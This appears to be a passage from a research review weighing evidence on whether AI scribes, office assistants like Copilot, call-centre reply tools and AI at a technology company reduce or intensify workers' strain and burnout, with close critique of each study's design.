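The third step is AI oversight, and the work it takes varies from note to note. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) piloted the same product in Hawaii and collected clinicians' ratings of 494 notes. About 84% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, including a fifth that needed none, but 13 notes needed changes to at least three-quarters of the text.

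### Three randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) report a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The main outcome was the time doctors spent in each note, and questionnaires covered task load and exhaustion. The table gives each scribe's effect compared with usual care, followed in brackets by the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

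| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Only Nabla saved a significant amount of time, and the saving was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla accounts for only about 23 of the 41 seconds, or less than eight minutes a day for someone who writes 20 notes.

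DAX users saved no significant time but ended up less exhausted than the comparison group, which counts somewhat against the idea that scribes help by saving time. The two scribes' effects on exhaustion overlap too much to rank them. Lukac and colleagues treat the exhaustion results as provisional because exhaustion was a secondary outcome in a fairly small trial. Doctors also used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the figures measure the effect of an employer offering a scribe. The effect might be larger for a doctor who used one in every visit.

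The scribes were not free of errors. Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies turned up "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns.

Afshar, Baumann and colleagues (2025) gave AI scribes to 66 practitioners in two American states, randomly sorted into three groups that started six weeks apart. Those still waiting served as the comparison for those who had started. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports the results over 24 weeks. A combined score for exhaustion and interpersonal disengagement, a feeling of distance from other people at work, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Time on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the top 3% of daily observations,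 so a few very long days had produced much of it.

Professional fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points. Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, calls this gain non-significant despite a p-value of 0.04, which would usually count as significant. Trials with two main outcomes, like this one, usually set a stricter threshold for each. Reduced exhaustion with little gain in fulfilment is roughly what the job demands–resources model predicts for a tool that removes a demand but adds little that motivates people.

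The third trial compared two scribes. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomised 160 outpatient clinicians to use both products in different orders, for about a month each, and analysed surveys from 136 of them. Burnout at work and in life overall fell with both products, but the trial had no comparison group working without AI. One product saved only 3.2 more minutes a day on notes than the other. Clinicians were more satisfied with it, but the difference in burnout between the two was not meaningful. Dr. Jayne (2026), in *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26*, a doctor's column on the health-technology site HIStalk, adds that the researchers took the first 160 volunteers, which probably favoured people who like new technology, and that the study ran over a holiday period.

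### A 13-point fall in burnout in 30 days

Olson and colleagues found a much larger change. Among the 186 clinicians in their burnout analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. They also report this as 74% lower odds of burnout, which is easy to misread because the share fell by only a quarter.

The study had no comparison group and probably overstates the effect, partly because doctors sometimes improve without AI, as the comparison group at UCLA did. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, describes a group of 3,442 doctors in which the average time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users in the same setting.

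Participants had volunteered, and only 272 of the 451 completed both surveys. Those who gave up on the scribe early are probably among the people who did not. The survey was not anonymous, and at five of the six health systems it was sent out by Abridge, the company that makes the scribe. The follow-up questions began "With Abridge", which reminded people what they were rating. Participants who liked the scribe and wanted to keep it had reason to answer generously, even without being dishonest.

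The measure also makes the change look larger. Olson and colleagues asked a single question with five answers and counted the top three as burnout, so a clinician who moved from the third answer to the second no longer counted as burned out. The average score fell only from 4.59 to 4.12 on a ten-point scale.

Task load gives a rough idea of the exaggeration. In Olson and colleagues' before-and-after study, it fell by 2.6 points out of 10, or about a quarter of the scale. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the preprint of the UCLA trial, combines the two scribes and finds a fall of 35.8 points out of 400, or about 9% of the scale. The true exaggeration is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because the questions differed and Olson and colleagues asked only about writing notes.

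The Hawaiian pilot, which also had no comparison group, found a smaller change in burnout with the same product. After three months, 40 of 79 clinicians reported burnout, compared with 47 before. Chance could easily account for the drop.

### Why the pooled estimate is so uncertain

A meta-analysis by Gong and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers 21 studies found in a search up to January, 13 of them about scribes. Work exhaustion fell by 0.35 points on average (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58), and the odds of burnout roughly halved. Both results are statistically significant, but both prediction intervals include no effect.

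A confidence interval gives a range for the average effect, while a prediction interval gives a range for the effect in a new setting, such as a hospital that is about to buy AI scribes. The prediction interval for exhaustion runs from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33, and the one for burnout runs from odds 94% lower to odds almost four times as high. These ranges are too wide for a hospital manager to plan around.

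The intervals are this wide mainly because each estimate is based on three studies. With so few, the usual formula multiplies the standard error by 12.7 for a prediction interval and by 4.3 for a confidence interval, so the prediction interval would be wide even if the studies agreed perfectly. Three studies can't rule out that scribes exhaust people in some hospitals, but the wide interval doesn't show that they do.

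The choice of studies is a more serious problem. The burnout estimate combines three before-and-after studies, including the one by Olson and colleagues, and pooling them does not remove a bias they share. The exhaustion estimate combines the trials by Lukac and Afshar with an uncontrolled study of a different tool, which drafts replies to patients' messages. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for lower mental workload and low for less burnout, which seems fair.

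### Sixteen minutes a day

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe with 6,770 who did not, at five American academic institutions. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) describes the design as difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. This removes trends shared by both groups, although adopters may still have differed in ways that changed over time.

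For every eight hours of scheduled work, adopters of AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on notes and 13 fewer minutes in the electronic health record overall, a cut of only 3%. A few of the minutes saved on notes may have gone to other work in the record. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports no significant difference in record time outside working hours. In it, Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, says the savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout" in earlier research.

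The large study did not measure burnout, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, so the puzzle of burnout falling when scribes save little time comes from comparing different groups of doctors. If the earlier falls in burnout were exaggerated, that would explain part of the puzzle. But the randomised trials also found lower exhaustion, and one of the scribes they tested saved no significant time.

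Some clinicians may benefit much more than the average. Those who used a scribe in more than half of their visits cut their note time by three times as much, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. Heavy use could explain large benefits for some people, but it does not explain the DAX result, because that reduction in exhaustion was an average over the whole group.

The minutes saved might also matter more if they came out of the evening, but the evidence that they do is poor. Pajama time barely changed in the crossover trial, and among heavy users in Hawaii it fell by 3.6 minutes a day, which was not significant. Scribes may still help by shortening the time that notes stay unfinished, since open notes can spoil a doctor's evening even if they take only 15 minutes to finish. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the typical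 time that clinicians with a scribe took to complete the paperwork for a visit fell from 24.4 to 17.3 hours, while it rose slightly in the comparison group.

Some of the relief may also come from paying more attention to patients, since a doctor who isn't typing can look at them. In Olson and colleagues' study, clinicians' ratings of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) quote one clinician who praised a scribe for much the same reason and another who found that it saved far less time than expected. Patients seem to have noticed little difference. In Hawaii, 92.6% of heavy users' patients said before the pilot that the clinician had definitely listened carefully, and 93.2% said so during it, though a score that high had little room to rise. If better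 conversations explained most of the relief, there would probably also have been a clearer gain in fulfilment than Afshar and colleagues found.

The case for reduced mental load is stronger. The Hawaiian clinicians' rating of the mental demand of writing notes fell from 12.3 to 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, although heavy users saved only 13.6 minutes a day according to the logs. Without a scribe, a doctor has to remember what the patient said during the examination, and may have to reconstruct it after several more visits. With a scribe, the doctor doesn't have to remember as much, even if the text takes as long to finish. This could be why DAX users were less exhausted without being much faster. Yet burnout did not fall significantly in Hawaii, despite the large drop in mental demand.

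Control over their work might also affect doctors' strain. Doctors at UCLA used a scribe in about one visit in three, so they presumably had some choice about when to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, Sucharitrak (2026) argues that distress over health records is partly about values and control, and that a tool that raises productivity but reduces control may leave doctors worse off. None of the three trials compared doctors who could choose when to use the scribe with doctors who had to use it, so there is no direct evidence on this.

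Finally, participants knew whether they had a scribe, and those who did may have felt better because they expected to. Doctors also seem to overestimate the time they save. In Hawaii, the number who reported spending eight hours or more a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6, which is hard to reconcile with the logged saving of 3.6 minutes a day, even though the logs covered only heavy users. A doctor who believes she has more free evenings may well be less exhausted, at least until the novelty wears off. Afshar and colleagues' trial lasted 24 weeks, so a brief burst of enthusiasm is less likely to explain its results, but enthusiasm that fades more slowly still could.

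Lower mental load and doctors' expectation that the tools will help are the explanations that best fit the results, but the trials can't separate them. Resignations and sick leave would be a better test because they don't depend on questionnaire answers.

### Extra visits

An employer can also turn the saved time into more work, as the manager in the insurance office did. So far the effect looks small. Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians who adopted the tools saw about half an extra patient a week, which brought in $167 a month per clinician.

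The average may not stay that low. According to epocrates, clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved more time but also added more visits, which took up some of the time saved. The clinicians in Olson and colleagues' study also became slightly more willing to fit in an urgent patient. Hospitals pay for these tools and will want a return. In primary care, a 20-minute visit brings roughly 20 minutes of work in the record, so one extra visit a day would take about 40 minutes, far more than the scribe saves.

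No trial has combined an AI scribe with a higher visit target, so the favourable results apply to clinics that leave the schedule largely unchanged. Extra visits would also mean more work for nurses and assistants. Sucharitrak warns that AI may shift work from doctors to these colleagues, whose burnout has been studied much less.

### Radiologists and AI that reads images

Radiologists, who interpret medical scans, use a different kind of AI, which marks possible abnormalities on an image. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a large survey in China, reports that radiologists who regularly used AI had higher odds of burnout, but the difference in prevalence was modest, at 40.9% compared with 38.6%.

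AI users had heavier workloads. They typically worked 45 hours a week and read 131 images a day, compared with 40 hours and 100 images among the others. The gap in burnout was 5.6 percentage points before the researchers adjusted for such differences and 2.3 afterwards. Unmeasured differences, such as the quality of a department's leadership, could account for some of the remaining gap. Burnout was more common among doctors who used AI more often. Liu and colleagues see this as support for their findings, but they acknowledge that burnout could have led doctors to use AI more.

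The link between AI use and burnout was much stronger among radiologists who had little confidence in AI or little wish to use it. In this group, those who used AI all the time had 2.5 times the odds of burnout of those who rarely or never used it, compared with 1.3 times among radiologists with high acceptance. Acceptance may therefore act as a personal resource that reduces the strain of using AI, though exhaustion may instead have made radiologists dislike the software.

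In *Radiologist burnout*, Parikh and Lexa (2026) compare this survey with another from China. That survey covered staff at 68 public hospitals, and radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence is too limited and contradictory to show whether AI helps.

AI that reads images may relieve doctors less than a scribe does, although comparing trials of one with surveys of the other can't prove it. A scribe takes over a chore and leaves the medical judgement to the doctor, whereas image software suggests a reading of the scan that the radiologist still has to read. Gong and colleagues' review includes a German study in which the time to read a prostate scan rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes with AI, but perceived workload did not change significantly.

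Disagreeing with the software also takes work. Parikh and Lexa report that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they rejected a finding the AI marked. Parikh and Lexa also cite evidence that people are likely to judge a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality if the AI detected it.

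## Office and call-centre workers given an AI assistant

An AI scribe takes over one large chore. Most office workers have no single chore that size, so their employers buy general assistants that help a little with many tasks. If an employer hands out such a tool without changing targets, meetings or job descriptions, any fall in job demands has to come from what employees do with it on their own.

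### Email, meetings and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's office programs. It summarises email chains and drafts replies in Outlook, transcribes and summarises video meetings in Teams, and drafts text and answers questions about documents in Word. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 employees who already relied heavily on these programs. A randomly chosen half got Copilot, and the firms agreed to keep the groups unchanged for six months. Employees did not have to use it for any particular task.

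The data come from the programs' own logs, so they don't depend on anyone remembering or reporting accurately. But Microsoft has an interest in the result because it sells Copilot. Its marketing team also recruited the firms, and three of the four researchers worked there.

The average employee with a Copilot licence used it in 41% of the weeks, and one in ten never opened it. The average was 6% at one firm and 75% at another. The firm someone worked for explained about twice as much of the variation in use as their earlier habits of emailing, writing and meeting. Dillon and colleagues suspect that differences in training or management explain the gap between firms, but they could not observe these. If they are right, only some employees got other job resources along with the licence.

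The table's licence column compares everyone who was given Copilot with everyone who was not. The regular-use column estimates the effect on people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given it.

| Weekly measure | Before the trial | Effect of a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −18 minutes | −50 minutes |
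| Email-free blocks of 30 minutes or more in the working day | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours | +5 minutes (not significant) | +11 minutes (not significant) |
| Writing in Word (regular Word users only) | 1.6 hours | +7 minutes (not significant) | +14 minutes (not significant) |

A firm that buys licences should expect a saving of about 1.3 hours. The larger estimate of 3.6 hours, a cut of 31%, assumes that Copilot made no difference to people who used it less often. If those people also saved some time, the true effect of regular use is smaller.

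Both figures may also overstate the effort saved. The logs count emails opened less than 15 minutes apart as one session, so someone who checks her inbox every ten minutes may appear to work on email all morning. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, which could reduce the recorded time even if they read and wrote nearly as much.

The demands of email fell, as employees spent less time on it but replied to as many conversations as before, and no more slowly. They also gained a job resource, time to concentrate, although the email-free blocks could still contain meetings or chat messages. Techno-invasion, the spread of work into private life, eased slightly. Employees saved 18 minutes a week outside working hours, or 3.6 minutes a working day, the same tiny saving that heavy users of an AI scribe made in Hawaii. The logs do not show whether people spent those minutes resting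 or writing a report, and Dillon and colleagues cite Danish research in which the spread of chatbots had no measurable effect on working hours.

Dillon and colleagues did not measure strain. Their trial was many times larger than any trial of AI scribes, and a short exhaustion questionnaire before and after it would have shown whether less email makes people less tired.

### Tasks one person controls and tasks that need colleagues to change

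Employees used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else, yet their meetings took up as much time as before. Dillon and colleagues think this is because changing a meeting requires other people's agreement. An employee can change how she handles email on her own, for example by having Copilot summarise a long thread and draft a reply, but she can't shorten a weekly six-person meeting if the other five still expect to talk for an hour. During the trial, the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, since each firm could buy at most 300 licences.

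Meetings may instead have become more useful, with people filling the time they saved in them. In a companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and two co-authors suggest that staff might move brainstorming into a meeting once software takes the notes. The kinds of meetings people attended should then also have changed, but they found little sign of this. People with Copilot did join meetings late or leave early more often, which anyone can do without coordinating with colleagues, but by only half a percentage point.

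Regular Copilot users finished documents with several authors about three days sooner, out of an average of 12, while documents they edited alone took as long as before. Catching up on colleagues' edits does not require the colleagues to do anything differently. Email also involves other people, so the saving seems to depend on whether others have to change their habits rather than on whether they take part. The three days are calendar time, not hours of work, and total time in Word did not fall.

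A direct test of this explanation would compare teams in which everyone has Copilot with teams in which one person does. Dillon and colleagues could only split participants into halves by the share of their close colleagues who had it, and they found no significant differences. Even in the higher half, the average share was 37%, so the comparison is weak evidence about a firm that gives everyone Copilot.

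This matters for strain because colleagues and managers set many of the demands in an office, such as meetings, deadlines and how fast a reply should come. When a whole team has an assistant, it could drop a status meeting and let people read the summary, but it could also come to expect an answer to every email within ten minutes because drafting one takes seconds. Copilot users in the trial faced neither change. Like the insurance employee before her manager raised the target, they had the tool without the higher expectations. They also did not choose to take on noticeably more documents, although people with AI tools sometimes do. Their relief may therefore be greater than employees would get once everyone's expectations have adjusted.

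### Customer-support agents with suggested replies

Call-centre staff have less control over their work than the Copilot users did. They deal with one customer after another, some of them abusive. Psychologists call the effort of staying pleasant emotional labour, and often blame it for burnout and resignations in call centres.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large software company. The AI assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and they followed 38% of them on average.

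The company trained agents in small groups in autumn 2020 and the following winter, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore make a difference-in-differences comparison, as in the large study of AI scribes. Managers chose who went first and could have favoured stronger agents. A pilot that randomised about 50 agents gave similar productivity gains, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all the other agents.

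With the assistant, agents resolved about 2.3 problems an hour instead of 2.0, a 15% increase. Each chat took 3.7 minutes (8.5%) less, and agents handled more chats at once. They dealt with nearly 2.8 customers an hour instead of 2.4, or about three more in an eight-hour shift. Resolution rates rose only slightly, and customer satisfaction stayed about the same. Each problem took less effort, but agents worked at a faster pace, so it is unclear whether the total demand on them fell.

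Emotional demands fell more clearly. Software rated the tone of messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and customers' messages scored 0.18 points higher after the assistant arrived, an improvement of half a standard deviation. Agents' own messages were already very positive and hardly changed. Before the assistant arrived, customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats. That share fell by almost a quarter, but agents also handled 15% more chats per hour, so requests per hour of work fell by about 14%.

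Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe stress, so they used staff turnover as a broad stand-in. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell by about 10 percentage points from 25%. Measuring turnover avoids the problems of questionnaires, but the evidence is weaker than that on output. An agent leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same person with and without AI, and the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

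Agents may also have stayed because they were earning more. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20% to 40% of an agent's pay, and they believed the assistant had raised those bonuses. But they warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them, which could leave agents working faster for their old pay. The study period was too short to show whether this happened.

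### New and experienced agents

With the AI assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain on this measure, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents who had the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

The assistant gives new agents several job resources, mainly feedback and a way to learn. Before it arrived, they had a weekly session with a manager, who often only pointed out their weak numbers. The assistant showed them, while the customer was still waiting, what a good agent might write. It could do this because its maker had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training it.

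When the AI assistant crashed, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although crashes were rare and the estimates are imprecise. The gain was mostly among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. New agents may therefore keep some of the benefit as a personal resource, such as skill or confidence, even when the tool is unavailable.

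Experienced agents already knew most of what the assistant suggested, yet they followed its advice more often as the months passed, and the quality of their work slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the suggestions may have distracted these agents, or that the agents may have accepted adequate replies to avoid the effort of writing better ones. The two explanations have opposite implications for strain, because distraction adds mental effort and copying removes it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found some evidence of disruption to top agents' workflows, which fits distraction better.

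The software company rolled out its assistant well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, using GPT-3, a model from 2020. The assistant could suggest a sentence or a link, and it offered nothing on topics it had too few examples of. Current AI systems can hold a whole support conversation and carry out the fix themselves. If a company lets them handle the easy questions, its human agents may get mostly the hardest problems and the angriest customers, so agents today may not see the same improvement in tone.

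### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists have more control over their working day than call-centre agents, but AI speeds up only part of it. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. AI reduced the demands of screen work, such as analysing data, writing code and preparing papers, but experiments still take as long as the equipment, samples and people running them require. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

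Few of the saved hours seem to have become free time. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about the survey, reports that nearly 30% of the time went into producing more research, about 20% into experiments and data collection, and another 20% or so into harder problems. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saves the average amount, a quarter is about an hour and three-quarters a week.

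Ideas are a resource for a scientist, and most respondents said AI had given them more access to insights from other fields. A long list of untested ideas can also be a burden, depending on the person. No customer is waiting for an answer, so a senior researcher may enjoy having plenty to choose from, while a doctoral student with one year of funding left may mostly see work she will never finish. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not examined the quality of the backlogged hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. About half of the scientists also said AI steered them towards safer projects, which could make their work less absorbing even as it gets quicker.

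The survey's main findings cover time, output and bottlenecks, not stress or burnout. The time savings are less certain than Copilot's because they rely on respondents' own estimates, and the doctors in Hawaii greatly overestimated theirs. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have too many frequent AI users. The survey also has no comparison group, so some backlogs may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a smaller laboratory budget.

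## A technology company whose employees chose to use AI

In the Microsoft trial, employees with Copilot spent less time on email and did not take on noticeably more documents. Staff at an American technology company with about 200 employees were also free to use AI or ignore it, but they worked faster, on a wider range of tasks and for more hours of the day, often without being asked.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, described the company in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. They call what happened there work intensification, meaning more tasks, a faster pace or fewer pauses within a job.

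### Eight months inside the company

The company offered AI subscriptions to all staff but did not require anyone to use them (ITPro, *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it*). The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, with on-site observation two days a week (Isarta, *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*). Ye attended meetings and watched how people organised their days and which tools they used. She also conducted more than 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*). If each interview was with a different person, she spoke to at least a fifth of the staff.

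In an interview with Counts, who writes for the Haas School, Ye said that she and Ranganathan had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work. She asked employees to walk her through their tasks, say what they now attempted that they would not have before, and describe how they felt at the end of the day.

This case is useful because the employees chose to use AI, so a requirement to use it can't explain their extra work. Some software companies now require their developers to use AI, and that requirement would be an obvious explanation for any rise in workload there.

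### Three ways the work grew

Employees used AI to take on tasks that used to belong to other people. Product managers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering work. A product manager who couldn't program once had to ask an engineer for a small feature and wait. With AI, she could try to build it herself, and once it worked she had less reason to ask next time. Staff found taking on this work empowering, and the company had less need to hire or bring in outside help. In other cases, employees may have no choice about taking on more tasks. A software professional in the survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues had to take over data science work after layoffs that the respondent attributed to AI.

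Work also spread into pauses, because AI made it so easy to start a task. Employees sent prompts at lunch, in meetings, while waiting for something to load, and in the evening when an idea came to them. Some sent one just before leaving their desks so that the AI would work while they were away. Each prompt took seconds to write but produced something to read afterwards. Landymore reports in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI* that some employees found their time off less refreshing than before. This is techno-invasion, a classic technostress creator, although much of it happened during the working day and so would not show up in a count of hours worked.

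The third change was that people kept several tasks going at once. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, and others ran several AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Employees also revived long-postponed jobs because AI could work on them in the background. They felt they had a "partner", but they kept switching attention, checking output and adding to their list of unfinished tasks. The programmer Willison (2026) recognised the pattern from his own work. He finds that working on two or three projects in parallel uses up most of his mental energy for the day within an hour or two. This is one person's account, but it suggests that supervising agents can be tiring.

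Researchers studied work intensification long before generative AI and mostly found it harmful. Mauno, Herttalampi and colleagues (2022), in *Is work intensification bad for employees?*, reviewed 44 studies from 2000 to 2020 and found links with burnout, stress symptoms and lower job satisfaction. The kind of intensification seems to matter. In one of the studies, of 2,200 Finnish employees, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a faster pace, with less idle time and more multitasking, scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on burnout, with the other predictors held fixed. For growing demands to learn new knowledge and skills, the corresponding figures were only 0.09 and 0.16.

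An Austrian study in the same review surveyed 587 workers twice, 15 months apart. Those whose pace of work had increased were more exhausted, while those who had to learn more were less exhausted. A product manager who learns to code may therefore be less exhausted than a colleague who spends every lunch break sending prompts, even though Ranganathan and Ye count both as intensification.

### Engineers who corrected their colleagues' code

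When a product manager writes code, an engineer usually has to check it before the company can use it. Engineers at the company reviewed and corrected the work of colleagues who were "vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI system in ordinary language and letting it write the program. Some also coached them. Vibe coding gave the product managers new abilities, but it added a job demand to the engineers' workload that they had not chosen.

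This makes it risky to judge an AI tool by asking only the people who use it most. A survey of the product managers might have found enthusiastic, productive staff but missed the burden their enthusiasm placed on another department.

Reviewers elsewhere describe the same burden. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, asking different groups different questions. Among the 322 who compared reviewing before and after colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% felt more mentally drained by reviewing and 24% disagreed. Developers also said more often than not that authors had become less able to explain their own changes. Some interviewees thought that subtly wrong code was a bigger problem when the author was new or came from another team, a description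 that would fit a product manager fairly well.

Developers who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Busy reviewers may have been more likely to use AI, so this doesn't prove that the tools failed, but it gives managers little reason to assume that the tools will handle the extra work. About one in eleven of the developers Newman and colleagues invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

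### How extra effort became normal

Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle that kept adding work:

1. AI speeds up some tasks, so people produce more.
2. Others get used to the faster pace and come to expect it.
3. To meet the new expectations, people rely on AI more.
4. With more help from AI, they attempt a wider range of work, which makes the working day fuller and raises output again.

The second step matters most for strain. Until expectations change, an employee who has taken on too much can drop the extra tasks and return to her old workload. Afterwards, the extra effort is expected, and dropping it looks like doing less than her job. Expectations can rise without anyone announcing a target. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that seeing colleagues do more created an implicit pressure. One worker had expected to save time and work less, but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more."

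The *Harvard Business Review* article presents the cycle as something that happened at the company. In her interview with Counts, Ye said more cautiously that such a cycle "can form". Eight months is long enough to see people speed up and colleagues adjust, but probably too short to see whether the cycle continues or levels off once everyone is busy.

This may also explain some of the difference from the Microsoft trial, where few close colleagues had the tool. At the technology company everyone had access, so whole teams could come to expect faster work. Comparing the two studies can't settle the question because they differ in too many other ways, including the tools, the occupations and how the researchers measured work.

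### Exciting in the moment, tiring on reflection

Ye was most surprised that employees gave different accounts depending on the period they were describing. They spoke of momentum and of being able to do more when they talked about prompting and experimenting, but looking back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect.

Both accounts can be accurate, because finishing a long-postponed project with AI is a challenge demand, which can engage and exhaust people at the same time. Prompting AI at lunch and in the evening also cuts into their recovery time.

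The contrast also makes it harder to measure how employees feel about AI. A company that asks for a rating right after someone uses the tool will mostly capture the excitement. It would learn more by asking at the end of the week, and about the job instead of the software.

### When autonomy adds to the workload

These employees had a lot of autonomy, which the job demands–resources model counts as a job resource. They could decide whether to use AI, for which tasks and at what time of day. That freedom also let them accept more work, start it during lunch and continue it in the evening, which increased the demands of their jobs.

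The equation for strain introduced earlier treats demands (D) and resources (R) as separate quantities, so it leaves out this route. Its invented coefficients can still illustrate what happens when one affects the other. A worker with average demands and resources has a strain score of 2.0. If AI and the freedom to use it raise her resources by one standard deviation, her strain falls to 1.6. If she then takes on new tasks until her demands are one standard deviation above average, her strain returns to 2.0. Raising her demands by another standard deviation brings it to 2.4, even though her resources are still above average and no manager has changed her targets.

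Her autonomy may not last either. Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates studied professionals who used mobile email devices in *The Autonomy Paradox* (2013). The devices gave them flexibility and control in the short term. But because so many of them answered messages at all hours, everyone came to expect it, and disconnecting became harder. They ended up with less independence, even though they had chosen the devices as a sign of it. If the same happens with AI, the worker in the example loses her extra resources while her demands stay high, and her strain rises from 2.4 to 3.0.

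This does not mean that autonomy is harmful in general. Mauno and colleagues describe a study in which employees with flexible working arrangements put in more effort than before, partly in return for the flexibility, but were still more satisfied and committed than other staff. The employees at the technology company controlled how they worked, but had no clear way to tell when they had done enough. A product manager with an AI assistant can always try one more idea, whereas a call-centre agent stops when the shift ends. The resource missing at the technology company may have been a clear limit on the work.

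### How far one company can support the conclusion

Ranganathan and Ye call their research "in-progress", and the findings come from a single firm in an industry whose staff are unusually interested in AI. Staff at an insurance office or a hospital might experiment much less. Novelty may also explain some of the behaviour, since the tools were changing quickly in 2025.

The study had no comparison group, so other causes could have added to the workload. A company of 200 people might be launching a product or putting off hiring for financial reasons, which would make employees busier regardless of AI. The comparison with employees' earlier work also relies partly on memory, which may be as unreliable as the Hawaiian doctors' estimates of the time they saved.

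The study also did not use a burnout scale. Feeling stretched and unable to disconnect is a form of strain, but it does not amount to burnout. ITPro's headline refers to "higher levels of burnout", but the article calls burnout a risk once the enjoyment of experimenting fades, which is closer to what the evidence supports. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace* questions whether the employees' sense of being more productive was accurate. If it was partly mistaken, the case for worrying about strain is stronger, because their extra effort achieved less than they thought.

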